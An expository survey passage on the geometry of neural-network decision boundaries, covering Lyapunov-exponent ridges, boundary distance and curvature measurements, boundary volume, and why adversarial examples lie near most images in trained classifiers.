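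### Ridges along the decision boundary

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023), Storm, Linander and colleagues looked for ridges in trained classifiers. Their first task had 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circular boundary. They trained fully connected tanh networks of different widths and depths on 90% of the points, minimising the squared difference between the output and a target of +1 or −1. Every network classified at least 98% of the points correctly.

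In narrow, deep networks, ridges of large positive exponents ran along the boundary. The ridges stood out more from their surroundings as depth increased, and in the deeper networks the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge. The second singular value was below one and shrank exponentially with depth. In the deeper networks, a small step across the boundary therefore changes the last hidden layer much more than a step of the same size along it.

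Unlike in the chain of tanh layers with fixed weights, the total stretch on the ridge did not keep growing with depth, because training limits it. The output has to change by about one unit between neighbouring training points on opposite sides of the boundary, and once it does, a steeper ridge does not reduce the loss further. If those neighbours are 0.01 apart on average, the network needs a total stretch of about 100. A four-layer network can reach this with a 3.2-fold stretch in each layer, and a 16-layer network with a 1.33-fold stretch. In keeping with this explanation, Storm and colleagues found that the ridges were higher when the training points were packed more densely.

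The ridges faded as the layers became wider, although the networks still classified accurately. Storm and colleagues suggest this happens because a wide network can classify without learning task-specific hidden layers. Even random hidden layers spread the inputs across so many dimensions that a linear output layer can separate the classes. To check that this is possible, they froze the random weights of two hidden layers and trained only the output layer. The error fell as the layers became wider, though a fully trained network still did better.

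In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a mathematical reason for the fading. They prove that for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights, $J^{\top}J$ has a spherically symmetric form, with a stretch that depends only on the input's distance from the origin. Such a landscape can't follow a boundary of arbitrary shape. The result also holds after training if the hidden weights hardly move, as happens in one way of taking the infinite-width limit. It does not apply to wide networks whose hidden layers adapt to the task, so width alone does not rule out ridges.

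Storm and colleagues trained networks with eight hidden layers of 50 units, starting from three weight scales that gave different initial distributions of exponents. After training, all three distributions were centred near zero, with positive values on the ridges balancing negative ones elsewhere, so an average over inputs would miss this structure.

### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each that reached 98.88% accuracy. To draw the map, they inserted a two-unit layer just before the output layer and retrained only those two layers. The inputs to the two new units gave each image's coordinates on the map, and the colours showed the exponents of the original hidden layers.

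The images formed ten clusters, one per digit. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of a cluster and clearly larger around its edge. The evidence that these edges lie near the boundary is indirect, because nobody can see the boundary in 784 dimensions. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often and had higher predictive uncertainty, as one would expect of images near a boundary. Storm and colleagues measured this uncertainty by averaging the class probabilities of ten networks with different initial weights and taking the entropy of the average, which is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly over the digits.

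They also followed an attack that changed an image of a 9 in small steps towards a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the path approached the boundary and then fell again on the other side. This is a single path, but it extends the finding to images outside the dataset. A low exponent at an image is also poor evidence that the image is safe, since this attack started where the exponent was low and still reached the ridge.

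Storm and colleagues suggest that networks with ridges and wide networks without them may differ in how easily an attacker can fool them. They did not test this or report attack success rates.

### Ridges in continuous-depth networks

In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If the corrections become small and numerous, the input follows a smooth path described by a differential equation. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a model defined this way, with a learned function $f$ giving the velocity at each point. Its Jacobian $Y$ starts as the identity matrix and evolves along the path according to $\dot{Y} = (\partial f/\partial x)\,Y$.

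Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two neural ODEs on the moons data, a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They used 4,000 training points, squared error and a running time of 10, divided into 100 steps. One model used the same velocity function throughout, while the other switched between five simpler functions. In both models, an affine output layer converted the final position into a prediction.

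Maps over the square from −2 to 2 showed a ridge along the decision boundary in both models. On the ridge, nearby points separated in every direction in the first model, but in the second they separated across the ridge and converged along it. The boundary plots alone would not have shown this difference.

The ridge and the boundary did not quite coincide because the exponent covers only the motion up to time 10, while the output layer sets the boundary between the classes in the final plane. The same mismatch occurs in the chain of tanh layers if the output layer places the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0. The ridge stays at 0, but the boundary moves to an input of 0.036 with four layers and 0.002 with eight. The error can thus be small in a deep network, but anyone who needs the exact boundary should compute the margin.

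Kuehn and Wöhrer also calculated exponents for part of the run, which let them see when the separation happened. In the first model, the largest exponents occurred early, and the ridge took about half the running time to reach its curved shape. In both models, the early motion straightened the curved boundary between the crescents and the later motion pushed the two classes apart.

### Penalising large exponents

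This timing suggested a way to reduce sensitivity during training. Kuehn and Wöhrer added a penalty to the loss, equal to a weight $\gamma$ times the average over the training points of

$$\max\{\lambda_{\max}([0, T_1], x),\ \delta\}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}([0, T_1], x)$ is the exponent from the start of the run to time $T_1$. Exponents below the threshold $\delta$ contribute a constant, so the penalty reduces only the larger ones. Experiments on the first model used a weight of 2 and a threshold of 0.05, and compared a penalty on the whole run ($T_1 = 10$) with one on the early part only ($T_1 = 2$).

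The penalty on the whole run lowered the exponents by a similar amount almost everywhere but hardly changed the predictions. The points travelled shorter distances, and the output layer compensated by amplifying their final positions more. Single-input measurements have the same scaling problem, in that a measure that ignores the last layer can improve while the classifier as a whole stays as sensitive as before.

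Penalizing only the early part removed the ridge around the origin and widened the band of inputs to which the model gave a confidence between 40% and 60%. The model still separated the data. In the second model, a weight of 20 and a penalty up to time 6 had a similar effect. The computation for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of $T_1$, so stopping the penalty at time 2 instead of 10 should also reduce this computation to about a twenty-fifth.

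Kuehn and Wöhrer ran no attacks and did not measure distances to the boundary, so they did not directly test their claim that the wider band improves adversarial robustness. A wider band means confidence changes more gradually across the boundary. An attacker who only wants to change the predicted class still needs to reach the 50% line, which could be as close to the data as before. The more plausible benefit is that the model would misclassify inputs just across the boundary with less confidence, so a system could flag them. The experiments cover two models with two inputs each, and they leave image classifiers to future work.

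### When a ridge marks the boundary

In a later theoretical paper, *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) explain why ridges appear in some networks and not in others. They analyse an ideal classifier for data whose exact distribution is known, and show that whether ridges appear depends on both the output measured and the loss used in training.

For two round Gaussian clouds of points with unit variance and centres 2 apart, the best boundary is the line halfway between the centres. The table gives the sensitivity of three outputs at different distances from that line. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss.

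| Output | On the boundary | 1 unit away | 2 units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one class | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Score trained with squared error | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Logit trained with cross-entropy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three have the same boundary, but the sensitivity map of the cross-entropy logit is flat. The first-order distance rule is exact only for this logit. The logit is twice the distance to the boundary and its slope is 2, so dividing the logit by its slope gives the correct distance everywhere. A classifier can therefore have no ridge even when its boundary is the easiest of the three to locate.

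The two-dimensional studies by Storm and colleagues and by Kuehn and Wöhrer both used squared error, which favours a ridge. In the neural ODEs, the affine output layer has the same slope everywhere, so any variation in the sensitivity of the score had to come from the motion. Networks trained with cross-entropy may not all have equally clear ridges.

With three or more classes, a boundary can be a valley of sensitivity instead of a ridge. On the line between two of three symmetric Gaussian classes, the two leading classes have the same probability. If that probability is above about 0.379, the sensitivity of the output probabilities is greatest on the line. If it is between 0.333 and 0.379, as it is close to the point where all three classes meet, sensitivity is lowest on the line. Panahi and colleagues confirmed both cases in a small trained network. In both, the direction of greatest stretching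 was perpendicular to the boundary, so the direction is a more reliable guide to the boundary than the amount of sensitivity.

A hidden layer's sensitivity can peak away from the decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues construct a network with two hidden units, one of which changes most steeply at the boundary. The other changes most steeply at a distance of 1 from the boundary and does not affect the output. The hidden layer's sensitivity is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1, although the part that affects the prediction falls from 1 to 0.42. In a network they trained on the moons data with cross-entropy, 19% of test points had a higher hidden-layer sensitivity than the nearest boundary point.

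They reduced this to 0.1% by fine-tuning with penalties that make sensitivity decrease away from the boundary and suppress changes that the output layer ignores. Accuracy stayed at about 97%, and the median first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18. Panahi and colleagues count the increase as improved robustness, but the fine-tuning also penalises changes to the logits to keep the boundary where it was. If the boundary stays in place, the distances to it can't have doubled. More likely, the flatter slope away from the boundary made the estimate too large.

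### Evidence from larger networks

In the closest test on larger image classifiers, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured how much a network magnifies small volumes of input space, which is the product of all the Jacobian's nonzero singular values instead of just the largest. They measured this at hidden layers because classifying correctly almost automatically produces some magnification near the boundary in the output probabilities. Training increased the magnification along the boundary in small networks with two inputs, and they report similar behaviour in deep residual networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This makes it less likely that ridges are peculiar to toy problems. But volume can grow because many directions stretch a little, so the result does not establish that sensitivity in the steepest direction peaks at the boundary.

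Other studies measured exponents in larger networks without mapping them. *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Akashi and colleagues, 2024) computed the exponents of a ResNet50 for one image from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The values were mostly positive, much more so than in untrained convolutional networks. A small text model, BERT-mini, gave similar results. By contrast, a five-layer network trained on points in a plane had mostly negative exponents overall, even though its first three layers were mainly expanding. The sign of an exponent therefore does not show by itself whether an input is near a boundary, and a ridge must have higher exponents than the surrounding inputs in the same network.

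In language models, the stretching of individual layers can be a particularly misleading guide to the stretching of the whole network. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tracked two small Pythia models through training. In the larger one, with 160 million weights, the average exponent of a single layer, after subtracting the growth in the signal's overall size, rose from 0.59 to 2.17. The exponent per layer of the whole stack rose only from 0.45 to 0.58, because the directions in which successive layers stretched became less aligned. The measurements used eight prompts of 16 tokens, and Farid leaves open whether the alignment predicts robustness.

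### What a ridge map adds to a plot of the boundary

For a network with two inputs, it is easier to plot the boundary by colouring each grid point by its predicted class, which takes no derivatives. A ridge map also shows how abruptly the hidden representation changes at the boundary, in which direction, and at what depth the separation develops. Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty on the whole run changed the exponents considerably but left the predictions almost the same, so a plot of predicted classes does not capture this information. The ridge map is therefore useful for understanding how a network classifies, or for deciding which layers to regularise.

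The case for mapping ridges is weaker when the goal is to find vulnerable inputs. A ridge's height does not give its distance from any particular image, and a wide network can lack ridges but still have a boundary that an attacker can cross, so the absence of ridges is no evidence of robustness. A full map is also infeasible for real images, which leaves only one exponent per image. The MNIST results suggest that this exponent could help identify images the network is likely to misclassify. The margin can serve the same purpose and requires only one forward pass, but none of these studies compared the two.

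## Measuring the distance and curvature of decision boundaries

The direct way to measure an image's distance from the decision boundary is to move from the image in a chosen direction and record where the predicted class changes. Repeating this in many directions gives the distance in each, and second derivatives at the crossing points show how the boundary curves.

### Slices through input space

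The simplest picture of a boundary is a two-dimensional slice. One chooses two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and colours each point of a grid by the class that the network predicts for

$$x + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2.$$

Each slice is centred on the image $x$, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are distances along its two axes. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), for example, uses slices of 41 by 41 points, each requiring 1,681 predictions. One axis follows the loss gradient, averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the image, and the other is perpendicular to it.

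Plotting the margin instead of the class also shows how quickly the network approaches a different answer. The loss is less useful for this because it is close to zero wherever the network is confidently right, leaving large areas of the plot blank, as *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) points out.

Distances within a slice are true distances in input space. Projecting all the dimensions onto the page distorts distances and can even put two very different images at the same point.

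### How the choice of axes changes the picture

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows four slices of input space around one image, for the same network and at the same scale. The decision boundary is strongly curved in two of them and flat in the third. In the fourth, which has random axes, the boundary is far from the image.

Most of this variation in distance would occur even if the boundary were flat. Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away in the L2 norm from a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. The boundary appears at 0.2 in a slice that contains the shortest path, and at 0.4 in a slice at 60 degrees to that path. For a slice with two random axes, the typical distance is $0.2 \times \sqrt{3072/2} \approx 7.8$, so a plot that extends to 1 in each direction would show a single colour. More generally, restricting an attacker to $S$ random dimensions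 out of $D$ multiplies the L2 distance by about $\sqrt{D/S}$.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that attacks on real networks follow this kind of linear scaling. When an attacker can change only a random subset of $S$ of the $D$ pixels, the required L-infinity budget grows by a factor of $D/S$, so an attacker limited to a quarter of the pixels needs about four times the budget.

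Networks also usually look robust along the line from one image to another. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) finds that this line typically crosses the decision boundary once, far from both images. Multiple crossings are more common between test images than between training images.

Even a slice through an adversarial example can miss a closer one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew a slice through a photograph of a panda and an adversarial example 0.189 away. A different attack found an error only 0.024 away, in a direction outside the slice. They also drew a slice through a CIFAR-10 image and two errors found by adding random noise. The boundary does not come close to the image in that slice, although the image has an adversarial example 0.12 away.

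*Model X-ray* (2024) draws slices through three images and extends the axes five times as far beyond them as an earlier study did, which shows much more of the boundary. Some plots rescale the axes separately for each image, and *DeepAdversaries* (2021) warns that this makes images difficult to compare.

A less obvious problem is clipping, which resets pixel values below 0 or above 1 to the nearest legal value. If a pixel is at 0.95 and the slice would raise it by 0.2, clipping allows only 0.05, so the actual change no longer points along the chosen axis. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) reproduced the clipping steps of two earlier studies on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of supposedly perpendicular directions was still perpendicular. In their own slices, they leave the pixels unclipped and shade the area where pixel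 values are illegal.

### Measuring distance in up to 50 dimensions

To get beyond two dimensions, Paiton and colleagues build a subspace around each image from directions in which the boundary is close:

1. An optimiser searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class and keeps every pixel in its legal range.
2. It then searches for the shortest such perturbation that is perpendicular to the first, then for one that is perpendicular to both, and so on. These perturbations become the axes of the subspace.
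3. For a subspace with a given number of axes, they draw 100 random directions, each a combination of the axes with normally distributed weights.
4. Along each direction, a binary search finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a point with the original class and a point with another class.
5. At the boundary points, they compute how strongly the boundary bends in each direction.

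The axis lengths are upper bounds, since the optimiser may miss a shorter perturbation. The binary search can also overestimate the distance, because it may return a later crossing when a line crosses the boundary several times.

If a network's ten logits were all weighted sums of the inputs, its decision boundaries would be flat and each image could have at most nine axes, one for each rival class. Any direction perpendicular to all nine margin gradients would leave every margin unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found 50 axes for every image, so the boundary around these images must bend. They stopped at 50 because of the computation required.

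The experiment used 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinary version and an adversarially trained one. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a decision boundary within a given L2 distance, calculated from the accuracies reported for the ResNet-50.

| Distance | Ordinary, 1st axis | Ordinary, 10th axis | Adversarially trained, 1st axis | Adversarially trained, 10th axis |
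|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the median distance is between 0.1 and 0.25 along both the first axis and the tenth. An attacker who can't use any of the nine best directions still needs only a slightly larger perturbation. Adversarial training raises the median to between 0.5 and 1 along the first axis, and to between 1 and 2 along the tenth.

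The distance grew most over the first few axes, then kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth. Perturbations became noticeable at about the twentieth axis for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one. Between the axes, the boundary mostly stayed at a similar distance, although in a few subspaces it was much farther away. This distance varied less in the adversarially trained network.

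These averages are probably somewhat too low. Paiton and colleagues left out every direction in which the boundary lay outside the legal pixel range, up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, and distant boundary points are more likely to be out of range. The problem was worse on MNIST, where many pixels are at their limits. In six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary MNIST network, about 90% of the boundary points were out of range, and the optimiser found fewer than 30 axes for over 95% of the images. So the evidence for large subspaces with a nearby boundary comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

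Training type affected the distance to the boundary much more than architecture did. The two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks had nearly the same distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had the more distant boundary, but the difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. However, both architectures are residual networks, and Paiton and colleagues tested only one training run of each version. Showing that architecture matters little in general would require testing a transformer or another very different design.

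Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. In the ResNet-50, the mix of wrong classes around an image became more even for eight of the ten original classes, all except birds and ships. In the WideResNet, the mix became more even for only six.

### How strongly the boundary bends

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius, so a circle with a radius of 2 has a curvature of 0.5 and a straight line has a curvature of zero. A decision boundary can bend by different amounts in different directions. If $g$ is the margin against one rival class and $H$ is its Hessian, the curvature of the boundary along a tangent direction $v$ of length 1 is, up to sign,

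$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^{\top} H v}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert}.$$

Dividing by the gradient's length makes the result a property of the boundary alone, so rescaling the logits does not change it.

The shape operator is a matrix that describes the boundary's curvature in every tangent direction. Its eigenvectors are the directions of greatest and least bending, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them, one fewer than the number of input dimensions, because one direction is perpendicular to the boundary.

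In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, and only a few directions were strongly curved. There were more strongly negative curvatures than strongly positive ones, and the paper uses this asymmetry to detect manipulated images.

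The curved directions were partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues extracted 200 shared directions from 100 training images and found that, near other images, the boundary was also strongly curved along the leading directions. The next table gives the share of a perturbation's length that lies within the subspace spanned by these 200 directions.

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
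| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The random value is the one expected by chance, since $\sqrt{200/3072} = 0.255$. Adversarial perturbations lie much more within the subspace, while the difference between two images lies mostly outside it. This helps explain why a slice towards another image tends to miss the nearest part of the boundary. Random noise within the subspace also caused more errors than noise perpendicular to it.

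Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stress that an attack's difficulty depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape. In the networks studied so far, the directions in which the boundary curves are also the vulnerable ones, but this does not mean that the curvature brings the boundary closer.

### What the newer curvature method corrects

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 images and ten axes per image, replacing the ReLU units with a smooth alternative so that the Hessian would capture the curvature. They found larger curvatures in their adversarial subspaces than in random ones, which agrees with the 2017 picture of a few strongly curved directions. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images. (Some training methods penalise curvature directly.) The WideResNet had a similar profile, though they tested it with only ten images and eight axes.

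Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for the principal curvatures are wrong. The usual approach computes the eigenvalues of $PHP/\lVert \nabla g \rVert$, where $P$ should remove the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues print $P = I - \nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$, which does this only if the gradient has length 1. Paiton and colleagues tested the formula on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal one divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the correct value is 0.1, and the average error was about 150,000.

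The criticism is less serious for the version that Poole and colleagues used, which rescales the gradient to length 1. In every test with $n$ dimensions and radius $r$, its average error was $1/(nr)$. The formula returns $n$ eigenvalues for $n-1$ curvatures, and the extra one, a zero, accounts for all of the error. If the code behind the 2017 measurements also rescaled the gradient, the measurements remain valid apart from one extra zero among thousands of values that were already close to zero.

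The new method works only with the $n-1$ tangent directions, so the extra value never arises. However, its general formula has the wrong index on a mixed derivative. Testing the formula on a sphere wouldn't expose this error, because a sphere's mixed derivatives are zero. Rotating the coordinates so that the last axis points along the gradient removes the affected terms.

The sign of the curvature also depends on the convention used. For an image at the centre of a circular boundary with radius 2 and margin $4 - a^2 - b^2$, the formula of Fawzi and colleagues gives a curvature of −0.5. Paiton and colleagues, however, describe a boundary that bends in towards the image as positively curved. Both groups report that curvature tends to be negative near ordinary images, but if they followed their stated conventions, they found opposite shapes. Testing the code on a circle before relying on the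 sign would show which convention it uses.

### How much boundary lies nearby

The distance to the nearest boundary point does not show whether the rest of the boundary is a single smooth sheet or has many folds. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure the amount of boundary in a region. This "volume" is a length for two input dimensions, an area for three, and an $(n-1)$-dimensional volume for $n$.

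The decision boundary's volume is impractical to measure directly, but it can be estimated from the volume of a thin layer around it. By Hermann Weyl's 1939 formula, a layer that extends a small distance $\epsilon$ to each side has about $2\epsilon$ times the boundary's volume. The layer's volume is estimated by drawing 100,000 random points in the region and counting how many change class under a fast gradient sign attack with budget $\epsilon$.

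The layer's volume complements the distance to the nearest boundary but can't replace it. Suppose a square with sides of length 2 surrounds an image with two inputs, and a straight boundary crosses the square 0.2 to the right of the image. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the layer covers 1% of the square. A second straight boundary 0.2 to the left would raise this to 2% without changing the nearest distance. If the first boundary instead moves from 0.2 to 0.9, the layer still covers 1%, although the image is much harder to attack.

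Burfitt and colleagues studied how volume relates to accuracy but did not test robustness. They trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. For convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume midway between the classes tended to rise with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

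The attack used for these measurements fails where gradients vanish, so a network with masked gradients can appear to have less boundary than it does. The layer may also be thicker than intended. Weyl's formula uses L2 distances, but the attack has an L-infinity budget, and the paper reports an average ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance of about 0.8. This ratio can't be below 1, since a vector's Euclidean length is at least as large as its largest coordinate. The calculation omits a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and for a randomly oriented flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions the ratio is about 44. The CIFAR-10 setting of 0.0025 around training images then corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.11, which is similar to the distance from many images to the nearest boundary in the ordinary ResNet-50. A constant ratio would not affect comparisons between networks, but the thin-layer approximation may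 not hold at this thickness.

### Isolated pockets or large regions

Random sampling around an image rarely finds adversarial examples, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested when they discovered them in deep networks. They proposed that these inputs form low-probability "pockets", but the rarity doesn't imply that the misclassified regions are small. Gaussian noise that moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 2.8 would cross a flat boundary 0.2 away only about once in 30,000 attempts, even if everything beyond the boundary were misclassified.

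Later work mostly contradicts the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Gu and Rigazio found that the pockets were relatively large and locally continuous. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) added noise to adversarial images and measured how many returned to the correct class. Returning all of them took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation. This rules out a small ball around each adversarial example, but not a thin sheet. In 3,072 dimensions, if points start in the middle of a flat sheet only 0.1 thick, random noise of length 2.8 would leave about two thirds of them inside it.

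Ford and colleagues provide evidence that the regions have depth. In one CIFAR-10 case, the network gave the wrong class a probability of 61% at the adversarial example, and moving 0.07 further in the same direction raised this to 99%. They also found slices in which an adversarial example and an error from random noise lay in the same connected region, with a nearly straight boundary. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the image can be calculated from the error rate under noise. For example, a 1% error rate under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away. For most images they tested from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance was close to this prediction. Some slices looked more complicated, for example when the two errors belonged to different classes.

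Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths that stay within a single class and connect two distant images that the network assigns to it. They started with a straight line and, wherever it left the class, moved its midpoint back into the class and repeated the procedure on each half. For CaffeNet, they found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images and for all 1,000 pairs in which one image was an adversarial example made from an image of another class. However, the class regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not.

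*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) set a stricter condition by requiring the loss to stay below 0.001 along each path, which means a probability of at least 99.9% for the class. In GoogLeNet, such paths could connect ordinary images to adversarial ones, but they had more bends than paths between two ordinary images. Along the straight line between two images, the loss peaked at an average of 5.8 for pairs with an adversarial image and 2.3 for ordinary pairs.

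They also found such paths in an untrained network, and they conjecture that almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected in high enough dimensions. If so, we learn little about adversarial examples in particular from finding a path. A path would exist whether the inputs lay in two large regions joined by a narrow corridor or one of them lay in a small pocket at the end of a corridor.

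The 50 perpendicular axes of Paiton and colleagues are stronger evidence because they show how much of the neighbourhood of an ordinary image is close to a boundary. The boundary mostly stays close across the whole subspace spanned by these axes. An isolated pocket would account for only one or a few axes and would leave most directions between the axes without a nearby crossing. The measurements cover less than 2% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and include several wrong classes, so they do not establish that all adversarial examples around an image form a single region.

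## Why trained networks have steep directions near most inputs

An ordinarily trained image classifier will probably have an adversarial example close to nearly every image. On CIFAR-10, this example typically lies within an L2 distance of 0.25, as it did for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured. At higher resolutions, an attacker can usually succeed with a smaller change to each pixel. Random noise with the same L2 norm as the adversarial change almost never changes the predicted class. Researchers largely agree on these facts but not on their causes. Some attribute them to the large number of input dimensions and the random initial weights, and others to what the network learns.

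### How sensitivity grows with the number of inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small input changes add up to a large change in a linear score, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the weights stay the same size. In practice, units with more inputs start with smaller weights, because engineers draw the initial weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. This keeps signals from exploding or dying out as they pass through the layers. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much of the effect remains.

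Take a single unit with $d$ inputs and Gaussian weights of variance $1/d$. The average weight has a magnitude of about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, so the L1 norm of the input gradient is about

$$d \times \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{d}} = 0.8\sqrt{d}.$$

That is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. If the inputs have unit variance, the output has a typical size of 1 whatever $d$ is. An attacker can flip the output's sign, by the first-order distance rule, by changing every input by about 0.023 standard deviations for the small image and 0.003 for the large one.

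For a deep ReLU network, the derivative of a logit with respect to one input is a sum over all paths from that input to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all the units along it are active, and nothing otherwise. The usual initialisation gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. With $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, the expected squared derivative is the number of paths, times the product of the variances along a path, times the probability that all $L$ units are active:

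$$(n_1 \cdots n_L) \times \left(\frac{2}{d} \cdot \frac{2}{n_1} \cdots \frac{2}{n_L}\right) \times \frac{1}{2^L} = \frac{2}{d}.$$

The widths cancel, so a typical derivative is again of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. The L2 norm of the gradient therefore does not depend on $d$, while the L1 norm grows like $\sqrt{d}$. The loss gradient combines the gradients of the logits and scales the same way.

The calculation assumes that weights in different layers are independent and that weights within a unit are uncorrelated, which makes the cross terms between paths average to zero. It also assumes that half of the ReLU units are active regardless of the weights, which is a good approximation at initialisation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the result to convolutional networks. Their theorems do not cover residual connections. Average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

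None of these assumptions holds after training, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. The L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, which here is proportional to the side length. PGD attacks also succeeded more often on the larger images, which suggests that the gradient growth did not merely reflect larger logits. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. Adversarial training weakened the growth, and removed it at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall. The dependence on size was nearly the same for photographs from 12 merged ImageNet classes, which were shrunk from 256 pixels per side instead of enlarged.

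During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap widened with $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network may tend to return to its initial gradients away from the training points.

### Is dimension itself to blame?

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) examines how image size affects vulnerability by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels. This adds no information to the image. Any classifier for the small digits also works on the large ones if it first averages each block, and an attacker then needs the same change per pixel as before. A linear classifier can do this by splitting each weight equally among the $b^2$ copies, which leaves the L1 norm of its gradient unchanged. Random initial weights make that norm $b$ times as large. Higher dimension therefore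 does not force a classifier to be more vulnerable, but ordinary training did produce less robust classifiers on the larger digits.

The same work contains a theorem that seems to make adversarial examples unavoidable. Suppose the images of a class lie in the unit cube with a probability density of at most $U$, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the cube. Then the share of the class's images that the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after some change of L2 length $\epsilon$ is at least

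$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U$ is 1 and the share at $\epsilon = 1$ is over 99%, however many dimensions the cube has. This is an example of concentration of measure, in which most of a high-dimensional volume tends to lie close to any set that takes up half of it.

Real images are spread unevenly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026) estimated the volume of a box around all the images of a class, using flips, crops and other variations to obtain enough images. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about $e^{-0.80 \times 3072}$. The density $U$ must therefore be at least $e^{2458}$, so the theorem gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reaches about 28, half the diagonal of the cube. At higher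 resolutions the boxes shrank even faster.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier as image resolution increased. They trained 192 networks on three datasets, each at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, using four architectures and either no defence or one of three. If the necessary change per pixel fell like $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, it would be 6.25 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. The root-mean-square change needed to attack 90% of the seed images successfully shrank by a factor of 5.5 for an adversarially trained EfficientNet, 2.4 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and 3.2 for an undefended classifier built on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The change shrank, as the theory predicts, but the amount depended on the network. The researchers leave open whether the data or the architecture is responsible.

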